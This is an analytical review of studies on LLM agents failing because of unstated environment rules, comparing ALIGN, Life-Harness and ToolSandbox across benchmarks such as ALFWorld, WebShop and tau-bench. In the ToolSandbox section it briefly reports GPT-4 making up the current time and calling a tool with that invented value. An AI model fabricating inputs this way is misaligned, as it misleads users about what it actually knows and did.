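Liu and colleagues tested the five kinds of agent described earlier, all using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In M³ToolEval, the fourth benchmark, agents solve problems by calling a series of software tools. The results are averages over the five agents.

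| Benchmark | Without ALIGN | With ALIGN | Gain in points | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (success rate) | 11.64% | 57.31% | 45.67 | 52% |
| ScienceWorld (score) | 16.21 | 26.28 | 10.07 | 12% |
| WebShop (score) | 47.86 | 54.45 | 6.59 | 13% |
| M³ToolEval (success rate) | 9.72% | 16.11% | 6.39 | 7% |

The shortfall is the difference between a result and a perfect score. ScienceWorld scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partial progress, so an average of 26 does not mean an agent finished 26% of the tasks. The M³ToolEval percentages imply a test set of 72 tasks, so the average gain is between four and five tasks.

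All 20 combinations of agent and benchmark improved with ALIGN. On ALFWorld, each agent solved 50 to 79 tasks it had previously failed, and failed 1 to 7 it had previously solved. The agents also visited more places. The plain agent went to 5.4 different locations per task, up from 3.4.

GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, started higher and improved from 73.88% to 93.28% on ALFWorld.

| Task type | Tasks | Solved without ALIGN | Solved with ALIGN |
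|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Clean and place | 31 | 29 | 31 |
| Heat and place | 23 | 3 | 18 |
| Cool and place | 21 | 15 | 21 |
| Examine in light | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Pick two and place | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 134 | 99 | 125 |

Heating accounts for 15 of the 26 additional tasks. The most plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1 relied on how real kitchens work, where people put food in the microwave and let go of it, while the environment requires the agent to keep holding it. Cooling has the same problem with the fridge. Cleaning doesn't, since people do hold a knife while washing it, and GPT-4.1 could already do nearly all the cleaning tasks.

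An agent can also get past this obstacle without a new interface. AgentSquare, a framework for assembling agents from ready-made modules, solved 16 of the 23 heating tasks with the same model and one particular memory module, and its overall success rate was 86.57%. It solved just one heating task with a different memory module.

Liu and colleagues also compared ALIGN with simpler ways of helping the plain Qwen2.5-7B agent.

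| Help given | Tasks solved, of 134 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 13.43% |
| List of valid actions at every step | 59 | 44.03% |
| Few-shot examples | 60 | 44.78% |
| Human-made interface | 63 | 47.01% |
| ALIGN | 81 | 60.45% |

Few-shot examples are worked solutions to similar tasks, placed in the prompt. They need no new code and improved the agent's performance two thirds as much as ALIGN did. Researchers commonly include them when they test agents on ALFWorld, so the 13.43% was measured with an unusually bare prompt.

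PhD students designed the human-made interface after studying trajectories and running their own experiments. The interface automatically moved the agent to the right place before each action, which should prevent a whole class of errors, but the agent solved 18 fewer tasks with it than with ALIGN's interface. This is only one interface by one group, so it is weak evidence of what a skilled designer could achieve. The result for valid actions is more informative, because the agent failed more than half the tasks even when it was shown every valid action.

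### Feedback against advance notice

Liu and colleagues removed each function in turn to find out which mattered more. On ALFWorld, removing WrapStep lowered performance by an average of 31.79 points, and removing InferRules lowered it by 6.72. The following averages for every version are calculated from the results for each agent.

| Benchmark | Neither | InferRules only | WrapStep only | Both |
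|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 11.64 | 25.52 | 50.60 | 57.31 |
| ScienceWorld | 16.21 | 18.44 | 24.23 | 26.28 |
| WebShop | 47.86 | 54.03 | 47.44 | 54.45 |
| M³ToolEval | 9.72 | 13.89 | 13.06 | 16.11 |

On ALFWorld, feedback alone produced about 85% of the full gain, and rules given in advance produced about 30% on their own. These add up to more than 100% because the feedback and the rules contain some of the same information. Once an agent has learned from an error message that it must go to the fridge, it no longer needs that rule in its prompt.

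Knowing the rules doesn't replace being told why an action failed, because an agent that knows every rule can still read "Nothing happens." without knowing which one it broke. An explanation also arrives when the agent needs it, while the rules may be thousands of words earlier in the context. Reasoning in writing can partly make up for the lack of explanations. With the rules alone, ReAct, which reasons this way, rose from 19.40% to 45.52%, while the plain agent only doubled its 13.43%.

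WebShop shows the opposite pattern, with nearly all of the gain coming from the advance rules. The plain agent's WebShop interface contains just one rule, about buying from the main page. Given that rule, the agent scored 61.23 both with and without WrapStep, which suggests that it never triggered the error message once it knew the rule. It is unclear why the error message alone didn't help, since it states the same rule.

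Feedback is more useful than rules given in advance when there are many preconditions and the agent needs to know which one it has just broken. When there is a single rule, one sentence in advance is enough. Feedback comes after the mistake, so it helps only if the agent can still recover. An agent can try again after finding a fridge closed, but a wrong "focus on" in ScienceWorld can end the attempt. ALIGN's message can help there only because WrapStep holds the action back. Likewise, an agent would need to know a rule about sending money or deleting files before acting, or the interface would have to check the action first.

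The comparison is partly confounded. WrapStep inspects the room and blocks actions as well as rewording replies. InferRules is at a disadvantage because the plain agent's ALFWorld rules include the wrong recipe for heating food.

The ranking also seems to depend on the model. AutoManual has a language model write a manual for an environment from an agent's experience. Liu and colleagues put ten of its ALFWorld rules into the prompt of the Qwen2.5-7B agent, which gained 15.67 points, compared with 47.02 from ALIGN's interface. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the manual added 36.57 points and the interface 32.09. They attribute this to the older model often issuing commands that differ from the intended action, so it benefits more from help at the moment of acting. The interface was also made with the older model, and it failed to recognize some of the newer one's phrasing, such as "use desklamp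 1 on X".

### Is misalignment pervasive?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the gains on all four benchmarks that misalignment is pervasive in interactive tasks. Their results show that uninformative interfaces can hide a lot of an agent's ability, but it is harder to infer from them how many failures hidden rules cause.

A gain in success rate can understate the share of failures that hidden rules caused, because one failure can have several causes. Suppose that an agent fails 80 tasks out of 100 and runs into an unknown rule in 60 of them. In half of those 60, it would also have failed to find an object it needed. Explaining the rule then rescues at most 30 tasks, although the rule was an obstacle in 60. The gain can also overstate the share. A message that names the next step may rescue an agent that knew the rule but had lost track of where it was, and blocking a fatal command also helps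 an agent that was only careless.

The interfaces also fix different kinds of problems. The ALFWorld interface deals mostly with preconditions, while the M³ToolEval interface mostly corrects the format of tool calls, for instance when an agent puts arguments in parentheses and the benchmark requires them after a comma. These format errors are a form of misalignment between agent and environment, but they don't involve hidden preconditions or ordering rules like those in ALFWorld.

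If the gains are a rough guide, the problem was severe for a small model in ALFWorld and modest in the other three environments. Four text-based benchmarks are too few to show that the problem is pervasive, especially when most of the effect comes from one of them and the bare prompt enlarges it. GPT-4.1 gained far fewer points than the small agents, but ALIGN removed 26 of its 35 failures. This is better evidence in one respect, because a capable agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, so its remaining failures are more likely to involve conventions it couldn't have guessed.

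In the transfer tests, an interface made with the plain agent improved the other four agents on every benchmark, by an average of 41.61 points on ALFWorld. Interfaces made with Qwen2.5-7B helped other models less.

| Model | Average gain, ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | M³ToolEval | Results that got worse, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.46 | 4.61 | 4.66 | 6.11 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.97 | 10.27 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 6 |
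| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.82 | 3.99 | 5.68 | 1.67 | 5 |

Every average improved, but 14 of the 60 individual results fell. On ALFWorld, the plain Llama 3.3 70B agent dropped from 52.99% to 43.28%, a loss of 13 tasks, while the planning agent with the same model gained 24 tasks. On WebShop, the plain Llama 3.1 8B agent dropped from 35.17 to 24.00.

An interface that only supplied missing facts should rarely do harm. Two features of the ALFWorld interface code may explain why this one does. The code rejects any command that doesn't fit its own patterns, which reflect how Qwen2.5-7B phrases things. It also includes the false recipe for heating food, which may do more damage to a model that follows written instructions closely. Either way, ALIGN partly learned to accommodate one model's habits, and the gain on that model overstates how much general information about the environment was missing.

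### Does the interface give answers away?

One objection is that ALIGN makes the tasks easier. A benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can solve a problem, but stronger models write ALIGN's interface and could include the solution in it.

Liu and colleagues classified all 312 messages and rules in their 20 interfaces. They counted one as describing the environment's mechanics only if it followed from the current state and the attempted action, and did not point to the target, spell out a solution or judge an answer.

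| Benchmark | Texts checked | Task-specific guidance | Borderline | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M³ToolEval | 91 | 19 | 0 | 72 |
| ScienceWorld | 79 | 2 | 6 | 71 |
| ALFWorld | 122 | 0 | 6 | 116 |
| WebShop | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 312 | 21 | 12 | 279 |

Some of the 21 problematic texts give a procedure, such as a recipe for mixing paint or an order for using decoding tools. Others tell the agent that its answer is wrong and invite it to try another. Liu and colleagues defend this feedback as a repair to the environment, which already computes whether an answer is right. But the feedback changes the test, because the agent can keep guessing until it is no longer told that it is wrong.

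The audit supports the main result on ALFWorld, where giving away answers can't explain a gain of 45 points. But it seems lenient in places. It found no task-specific guidance in ALFWorld, although the rules printed for the plain agent list five steps for heating food, which looks like a solution procedure. The steps are wrong, so they gave nothing away. Liu and colleagues also write that WrapStep explains why an action failed but "never what to do next", yet the WebShop message advises the agent to go back to the product page and suggests which link to click.

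Two of their supporting arguments are weaker still. The first is that the procedural guidance occurs in the two benchmarks with the lowest gains, but one of these, ScienceWorld, had the second-highest gain by their own averages. The second is that a list of valid actions is more overt help than ALIGN gives, yet raised success less. But an agent given such a list must still choose an action, whereas guidance such as "go to the fridge first" tells it which one to take.

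After the audit, Liu and colleagues added an instruction to the Optimizer's prompt that forbids mentioning a task's target or spelling out full procedures. They had already generated the interfaces used in the published results, so those results don't show how much the restriction would reduce performance.

It is also unclear whether the Analyzer saw correct solutions. Liu and colleagues state that it needs no gold trajectories (records of correct solutions) and learns only from failed attempts and the environment's evaluation of them. Yet one Analyzer prompt they print for ALFWorld has a section headed "Gold Action and Observation Sequence", with a placeholder for the contents. The placeholder may have been left empty, so this doesn't prove that the Analyzer saw any solutions. The M³ToolEval interface also contains the expected answer to one task, an email address, in a note saying that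 the address might be impossible to find. The note appears only after a wrong answer has ended the attempt, so it can't have raised the score, but the models that wrote it must have got the address from somewhere, perhaps from the environment's own feedback.

The question matters for anyone who wants to use ALIGN in other environments. Comparing a failed attempt with a correct one makes a hidden rule much easier to spot, because the correct attempt shows the missing step. If nobody has yet solved the tasks in an environment, there is no correct attempt to compare. Running ALIGN on ALFWorld with that section left blank would show how much ALIGN depends on having one.

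### Should a benchmark state its rules?

People disagree about ALIGN because they disagree about what benchmarks are for. Liu and colleagues think that a poor interface obscures an agent's real reasoning ability, and they urge designers to provide richer observations. The plain agent's rise from 13% to 60% on ALFWorld, with the same model and tasks, strongly supports their view. The 13% figure was therefore not a measure of how well the model plans household chores.

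But working out unstated rules is a useful ability too. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* notes that agents on unfamiliar websites, or with new sets of functions, learn how actions change the state only by acting. A benchmark that explains all its rules can't measure how well they do that. Agents can also learn ALFWorld's rules from its raw replies. AutoManual and a similar method, WALL-E, left the error messages unchanged and reached 97.4% and 95% with models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation.

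Those methods could learn from earlier attempts, but an agent new to ALFWorld has none to learn from. A fair test of whether an agent can discover a rule has to provide either replies that distinguish one mistake from another or enough practice for the agent to tell them apart. Fifty steps of "Nothing happens." provide little of either. The rules also have to be new to the model. ALFWorld has been public since 2020, and many papers print its rules in their prompts, so a recent model may succeed by remembering the rules rather than working them out.

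Researchers should test agents both with and without the rules and publish both scores. The difference estimates how much an agent's score drops when it has to discover the rules itself. But researchers often test only one level of disclosure, and that level varies between papers. In ScienceWorld, *State2State* (2026) gives the agent generic templates for its commands. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* adds a worked demonstration of finding a non-living thing, and uses it even for tasks about boiling and freezing. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* explains the danger of "focus on" to a second model, which predicts the result of each action before the agent takes it. All three papers report ScienceWorld scores, but for agents that start with different information.

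## Life-Harness: sorting failures by cause across eight environments

ALIGN's gains show that a better interface helps, but not how many failures began with an unstated rule. A more direct approach is to read failed attempts and sort them by cause, as Xu, Wen and Li (2026) did for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*. They then built Life-Harness, which intervenes at four points in the agent's loop, and tested it in eight environments. A harness is the code around a model that runs the loop, including the interface, checks on actions and recovery from errors.

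Qwen3.5-4B solves 74.0% of the problems from a Harvard-MIT mathematics competition but only 43.1% of the household tasks in ALFWorld. Life-Harness starts from this contrast and argues that such failures often come from a mismatch with the environment rather than from weak reasoning. The contrast is only suggestive, since keeping track of the state of a kitchen for 50 steps takes different skills from solving a mathematics problem.

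### Customer service and other environments

Four of the environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, OS and DBBench) come from AgentBench, a 2024 collection of tests for agents. In OS, the agent runs shell commands to answer questions about a computer's files, and in DBBench it queries and edits a database.

Three more involve customer service. In τ-bench (2024), the agent works for an airline or an online shop, and another language model plays the customer. τ²-bench (2025) adds a phone company, where the customer also controls part of the environment. The agent can enable roaming on the customer's account, but only the customer can turn on the Data Roaming switch on the phone. The agent therefore has to ask the customer to satisfy some preconditions. The last environment, AppWorld (2024), simulates everyday apps that the agent operates through their programming interfaces.

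The customer-service rules are closer to real business rules than ALFWorld's are. The phone company will not resume a suspended line until the customer has paid all overdue bills. The shop accepts only one exchange or return per delivered order. If an agent exchanges a lamp and then tries to exchange the chair from the same order, it finds that it should have put both items in one request. It got no earlier warning because the first exchange succeeded.

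These rules may not be hidden, since Xu and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent reads the tools' formats and the company's policies before its first action. An agent that ignores a policy it has read is not misaligned with its environment in Liu and colleagues' sense.

### Four kinds of failure

Xu and colleagues had Codex, a coding agent, read each failed training attempt and assign it one main cause, then reviewed the labels by hand.

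| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action realization | The intention is reasonable, but the environment can't execute the output | The agent writes a database query as ordinary text instead of sending it through the tool |
| Environment contract mismatch | The action is executable but misuses the tool or breaks the protocol | The agent skips a required intermediate tool, or submits its answer too early |
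| Trajectory degeneration | The agent repeats itself, stalls or fails to recover | The agent keeps acting while the environment keeps replying "Nothing happens" |
| General reasoning | The agent follows the protocol but decides or calculates wrongly | The agent filters a table by the wrong condition |

Failures involving ordering rules fall mostly into the second category, which explicitly includes calling tools in the wrong order. It also includes answers in the wrong format, such as an explanation where the database task requires an exact value.

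Broken preconditions are harder to classify. If an agent tries to resume a phone line before the customer has paid, it has called its tools in the wrong order, so the failure is a contract mismatch. An agent that examines cabinets from across the room has made the same kind of mistake, but the labelling rules list repeated "Nothing happens" replies as a sign of trajectory degeneration. So the label can depend on how the environment responds and whether the agent repeats the mistake. None of the categories shows whether anyone had told the agent the rule.

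All four kinds of failure occurred, and the most common kind varied substantially between environments. The average rate at which agents fail because of hidden rules would therefore depend mainly on which environments were included.

### Labelling order

Many failed attempts contain more than one mistake, so Codex checked the categories in table order and stopped at the first that fit. Xu and colleagues chose this order so that later symptoms would not hide an earlier interface failure. For example, if an agent writes its tool call as plain text, nothing happens, and it runs out of steps, the malformed call counts as the cause rather than the wasted steps.

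The same order makes interface problems look more common and reasoning errors less common. Suppose that among 100 failures, 30 contain only a malformed action, 40 contain only a reasoning error, and 30 contain both. Checking for malformed actions first gives 60 action failures and 40 reasoning failures, while checking for reasoning errors first gives 30 action failures and 70 reasoning failures. Classifying each failure by its "earliest dominant bottleneck", as the main text describes, would reduce this effect, but the detailed rules assign an attempt to a category if any one of its conditions holds.

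Some of the conditions are also broad enough that they may include general reasoning failures. Buying the first product a search returns, without comparing it with others, counts as trajectory degeneration, although it could just as well be poor judgment. The share of general reasoning failures is therefore best read as a minimum.

The labels also describe the failures of one small model, and a different model might fail for other reasons in the same environment. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses on six benchmarks and found that the harnesses' ranking depended on both the model and the task. It also separates failing to solve a task from failing to finish properly, because an agent can finish without an error and still not solve the task.

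### One rule in four layers

Life-Harness has four layers. The phone company's rule about overdue bills appears in all of them.

- The environment contract layer adds rules to the tool descriptions that the agent reads at the start. The description of the command for resuming a line now includes the condition that the customer has paid all overdue bills.
- The procedural skill layer searches a library of short procedures and adds the most relevant one to the prompt. For a loss of service, the procedure is to look up the bills, request payment, wait for the customer to pay, resume the line and have the customer restart the phone.
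- The action realization layer checks each command before the environment executes it. It blocks an attempt to resume the line while a bill is overdue.
- The trajectory regulation layer adds information to replies and watches for loops. When the agent looks up the bills, this layer lists the overdue ones and the steps that should follow.

A layer's name only loosely indicates which category of failure it addresses. The action realization category covers malformed output, but in customer service the action realization layer mostly enforces preconditions.

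In each of six rounds, Qwen3-4B attempted up to 50 training tasks, and a second language model, which wrote the contents of the layers, read the trajectories and proposed changes. Xu and colleagues kept a change only if it raised accuracy on the same batch of tasks. They then froze the harness and tested it on tasks they hadn't used to build it.

### Results for Qwen3-4B

The harness raised Qwen3-4B's average from 27.9% to 59.5% on the four AgentBench environments and from 36.3% to 71.0% on the three customer-service environments. In AppWorld, the model solved three of 57 tasks with the harness, up from one without it.

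These gains are a poor measure of how much information was missing, because they depend on the method used to find it. Two other automated methods, Meta-Harness and AHE, used the same agent, training batches and number of rounds as Life-Harness. They averaged about 36% and 57% over the seven environments other than AppWorld, compared with 64% for Life-Harness and 31% with no harness.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) points out that similar gains can come from reformatting answers that were already correct or from solving new tasks. Life-Harness does some of both. In OS, it strips units and surrounding text from numerical answers. In DBBench, it changes an empty result to 0 when the grader expects a zero. One of its WebShop skills is the advice that going about 5% over budget can be acceptable. These are benchmark conventions, and learning them doesn't help an agent understand how a shop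 or a database works.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* also recommends separating reliability from coverage, the range of tasks an agent can solve at all. Xu and colleagues ran every customer-service task three times, so the two can be compared in their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Environment | Tasks | Solved at least once: no harness | With harness | Solved all three times: no harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
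| Airline | 20 | 13 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Retail | 40 | 28 | 32 | 10 | 18 |
| Telecom | 40 | 19 | 40 | 3 | 31 |

In the airline environment, the harness helped the agent solve almost no tasks that it had always failed without it. The agent could already solve 13 of the airline tasks some of the time, so it had enough information to succeed, and the harness mainly prevented occasional mistakes. In the phone company environment, the agent had failed more than half of the tasks on all three runs, and with the harness it solved every one at least once. This looks much more like a case where the agent lacked a procedure and the harness supplied it, although the harness also checked the agent's actions and suggested next steps.

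### Removing one layer at a time

Xu and colleagues removed each layer in turn and reported the relative loss of accuracy. Converting those losses into success rates makes them easier to compare with the agent's results without a harness.

| Environment | No harness | Full harness | Without contract layer | Without skills | Without action checks | Without trajectory layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
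| Airline | 35.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 23.0% | 58.0% |
| Retail | 48.0% | 63.0% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| Telecom | 25.8% | 90.0% | 75.6% | 74.3% | 80.9% | 57.4% |
| ALFWorld | 16.5% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 11.9% |
| WebShop | 29.5% | 45.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 33.5% |
| OS | 21.5% | 39.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DBBench | 44.0% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

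In ALFWorld, the full harness solved 96 tasks. Removing the contract layer reduced this to 95, a 1.0% relative drop in accuracy, while removing the trajectory layer reduced it to 13, an 86.5% drop.

In ALFWorld, the rules about order appear in two layers. The contract layer adds the order of steps to the description of the action tool, and the skill layer reminds the agent to pick up an object before heating, cooling or cleaning it. When one layer is missing, the other still supplies much of the same information. Xu and colleagues did not report a version without both, so their results don't show whether ALFWorld agents need to know the rules or only need something to break their loops.

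Besides breaking loops, the trajectory layer tracks the agent's location, what it is holding and which places it has visited. It divides the task into stages, such as finding, taking and heating, and proposes a specific legal action for the current stage. An agent that reads "go to microwave 1" at the right moment doesn't need to know why. When time is short, the layer can make the agent put the object down at its destination. ALIGN's interfaces don't substitute actions in this way, so the 88.1% depends more on the harness's own planning than ALIGN's results do.

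The ALFWorld agent with three layers solved five fewer tasks than the agent with none. The airline and OS agents also did worse without action checks than without any harness. The layers evolved together, so one may cause problems that another normally corrects. In ALFWorld, for example, the action checks block a command after repeated invalid attempts, and an agent that gets no suggestion of what to do instead may get stuck. Whatever the reason, the loss from removing a layer doesn't measure that layer's share of the benefit.

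Action checks matter most in the airline and OS environments, with losses of about 60% in each, but probably for different reasons. In the airline environment, this layer checks company policy preconditions, such as whether a booking qualifies for cancellation and whether the payments add up to the exact price. In OS, it converts malformed output into working shell commands, which has little to do with preconditions. DBBench depends most on the contract layer, which supplies exact table and column names that an agent can't reliably guess, however well it reasons.

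In ALIGN's ablation on ALFWorld, removing help during the attempt also did much more damage than removing the advance rules. On WebShop, however, nearly all of ALIGN's gain came from advance rules, whereas Life-Harness lost 26.4% without its trajectory layer and only 4.4% without its contract layer. One likely reason is that Life-Harness also blocks a purchase while a required color or size is unselected, so an agent that doesn't know the rule cannot easily break it.

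### The same interface with other models

Xu and colleagues reused the harness unchanged with 17 other open models. It raised the score in 132 of 144 combinations of model and environment, made no difference in four and lowered it in eight. Seven of the eight losses involved newer Qwen models that already scored at least 83% without the harness.

They also tested the interfaces that Liu and colleagues had released for ALIGN. The ALFWorld results below cover six of the 18 models. ALIGN's figures come from its own set of test tasks, so small differences mean little.

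| Model | No added interface | ALIGN | Life-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 59.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 12.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0% | 64.9% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 0.9% | 3.7% | 11.9% |

ALIGN still worked for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was developed with, but all six Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models in the study did worse with it than without it. This supports the suspicion that its ALFWorld interface had adapted to one model's phrasing. Life-Harness allows more variation in phrasing because it corrects commands that nearly match a legal one, if the verb is compatible.

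Training a model on one set of tools doesn't remove the problem either. xLAM-2-32B is Qwen2.5-32B trained further on tool use related to τ-bench. Without a harness, it beat the original model on the airline and retail tasks but did much worse on ALFWorld (37.6% vs. 70.6%) and DBBench (5.3% vs. 55.3%). With Life-Harness and no further training, the original model had a higher average on the airline and retail tasks than xLAM-2-32B.

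### Stronger models

Three commercial models attempted the 109 ALFWorld tasks without Life-Harness. GPT 5.5 solved 93.6% (seven failures), Opus 4.8 solved 97.2% (three) and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96.3% (four). All three beat every smaller model in the study, including those that used Life-Harness. GPT 5.5 did about as well as GPT-4.1 had with ALIGN, although the test tasks were different.

Hidden preconditions in ALFWorld can therefore explain very few failures by models of this strength. The models may remember the rules, guess them or work them out from the environment's replies. AgentBench's version normally lists the available actions at each step, which makes this easier.

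Across the seven environments other than AppWorld, Life-Harness still raised the average by 2.8 points for GPT 5.5, 4.4 for Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Little of this can come from ALFWorld. Opus 4.8 had only three tasks left to solve there, which could add at most 2.8 of the about 31 points it gained in total across the seven environments. The rest must come from business policies, database conventions and other details of the remaining six environments that a model is less likely to know in advance.

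Other studies have also found that weaker models usually gain more from better harnesses. Another method for improving harnesses automatically, *HarnessX* (2026), added 44.0 points on ALFWorld for Qwen3.5-9B and 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In software engineering, *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared OpenCode, a full-featured harness, with a minimal one. OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.67 for its successor Qwen3.7-Max. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a similar result from Harness-Bench, a benchmark of model and harness combinations.

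A model also seems to need some minimum ability to benefit from a harness. *Beyond the Model* suggests that a very weak model can't reliably use a complex harness, and Xu and colleagues' results fit this. Llama-xLAM-2-8B stayed below 12% on ALFWorld even with Life-Harness. In AppWorld, the hardest of the eight environments for small models, Qwen3-4B solved two more tasks with the harness, while the much stronger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from solving 31 of the 57 tasks to solving 42.

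A harness that gets in the way can also affect a strong model more than a weaker one, even when the strong model needs little help. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested agents on scientific research tasks. MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% with every harness. Switching to Claude Opus 4.7 added 11.5 points with a minimal harness but only 6.1 with Claude Code, which is more structured. The study didn't isolate hidden rules, so it provides little evidence of how many of them Opus 4.7 was missing.

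Small models from 2026 still seem to fail because they lack an environment's conventions. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), a ReAct agent using Gemma-4-26B-A4B solved 95.8% of ALFWorld's simple pick-and-place tasks. It solved none of the 93 tasks that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or using a lamp, even with five attempts at each. Bad planning is unlikely to explain all of these failures, since the agent could find and carry objects so well. With the paper's own method, which adds a model that predicts the effects of actions, the same agent solved 95.2% of the cooling tasks on the first attempt.

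The same paper reports a first-attempt success rate of 14.9% for Qwen3.5-9B with ReAct, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 56.9% for that model without their harness. The figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different test tasks and prompts and gave the agent different information.

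## ToolSandbox: phone tools that depend on one another

Apple's benchmark ToolSandbox (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) includes hidden rules on purpose, whereas in most of the environments so far they were a by-product of how someone wrote a simulator. It simulates a phone with 34 tools for jobs such as sending messages, setting reminders and looking up share prices. GPT-4o plays the phone's owner, who asks for something without mentioning the phone's settings. Many tools work only if a setting has the right value, and the agent can change the settings with other tools.

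| Setting | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Cellular service | Sending a message works only when it is on |
| Wi-Fi | Searches that use outside web services work only when it is on |
| Location service | Finding the phone's current location works only when it is on |
| Low battery mode | Turning on any of the other three works only when it is off |

Of the benchmark's 1,032 scenarios, 192 test these dependencies. Lu and colleagues call this category "state dependency".

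### Sending a message without service

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. A successful attempt goes roughly as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the user for the missing details | The user supplies them |
| 2 | Searches the contacts | A phone number |
| 3 | Tries to send the message | A ConnectionError |
| 4 | Turns on cellular service | The setting changes |
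| 5 | Sends the message again | The message goes out |

If low battery mode is also on, step 4 fails with a PermissionError. The agent must then turn off low battery mode and retry turning on cellular service before it can send the message.

The messaging tool's documentation explains the ConnectionError with "If cellular service is not on". This is far more informative than ALFWorld's "Nothing happens." Even the names of the two errors distinguish a missing connection from a blocked change to a setting. An agent that understands the error can usually fix the problem with one more call.

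The rules are also easier to guess than ALFWorld's. Most people know that a phone needs a signal to send a text, and Lu and colleagues expected agents to use such knowledge. They write that an agent can discover the dependencies only by trial and error, but ToolSandbox generates the agent's tool descriptions from the same documentation that explains the error. If those descriptions include the line about cellular service, the precondition isn't hidden from the agent.

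### Milestones and minefields

An agent can complete the messaging task in several ways. It might check the cellular setting before trying to send anything, or look up the contact after fixing the connection. ToolSandbox therefore doesn't compare the attempt with one correct sequence. It looks for milestones, which are events that must happen, and enforces only the order that matters. The messaging scenario has four:

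1. Cellular service changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right text and phone number, after milestone 3.

Each milestone gets a similarity between 0 and 1, depending on how closely some turn in the conversation matches it. ToolSandbox finds the matching that gives the highest average without breaking the required order. Minefields are events that must not happen, and any match with one reduces the score to zero. With m milestones,

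score = (1/m) × (sum of the m similarities) × (1 if the attempt avoids every minefield, otherwise 0).

Minefields mostly appear in scenarios that the agent can't complete because a tool is missing. In one, the agent can't look up the current time, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences would have to use an invented value. GPT-4 made up a time, called the tool and scored zero.

The score gives partial credit for milestones, so it is not a success rate. An agent that turns on cellular service, finds the contact and then gives up has reached two of four milestones, so it scores about 50% without sending anything. The failed attempt to send in step 3 does not affect the score, because Lu and colleagues count turns separately.

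### Larger models that did worse in 2024

These were the average scores of the ten models that could read a tool's reply. "Several calls" covers all scenarios that need more than one tool call.

| Model | State dependency | Several calls | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.5 | 66.2 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 80.1 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.5 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
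| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.5 | 49.8 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.5 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 39.3 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 7B | 27.1 | 18.3 | 31.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 9.5 | 29.8 |

Three other open models could issue tool calls but not read the replies, and they scored 4.0 or less on state dependency.

GPT-4 scored 13.4 points below the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on state dependency, and Claude 3 Opus scored 10.0 points below Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' tendency to issue tool calls in parallel, even when one depended on another. In their example, GPT-4 searches for a holiday and gets a ConnectionError because Wi-Fi is off. It then issues calls in parallel when it should turn on Wi-Fi before repeating the search. ToolSandbox is designed to expose such conflicts, so the search can fail again.

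If this explanation is right, the larger models often chose the correct setting to change but did not wait for the change to take effect. The explanation is plausible, but Lu and colleagues did not test it by limiting the models to one call at a time. GPT-4o scored 84.0, so the problem doesn't affect every large model.

Lu and colleagues also found that when dependencies were nested, models often lost track of unfinished steps and repeated errors as a result. In one trajectory, GPT-4 needed the phone's location, found that low battery mode was blocking it and turned that mode off. It then asked for the location again without first turning on the location service.

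All ten models in the table scored higher on state dependency than on multi-step scenarios in general. Partial credit for changing a setting may explain some of the difference, but the difference still suggests that unstated dependencies were not the hardest part of the benchmark when the environment reported them clearly. GPT-4o scored much lower, at 42.0, in scenarios with a missing tool.

### Telling a newer model the rules

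In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent gains from knowing the dependencies in advance, which the 2024 scores don't show. They wrote out the dependencies by hand and gave them in different ways to an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They tested it on a sample of 120 ToolSandbox scenarios. These are the scores for state dependency.

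| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 62.8 |
| Plain agent with the dependencies in its prompt | 79.6 |
| Language model plans the order of calls | 70.7 |
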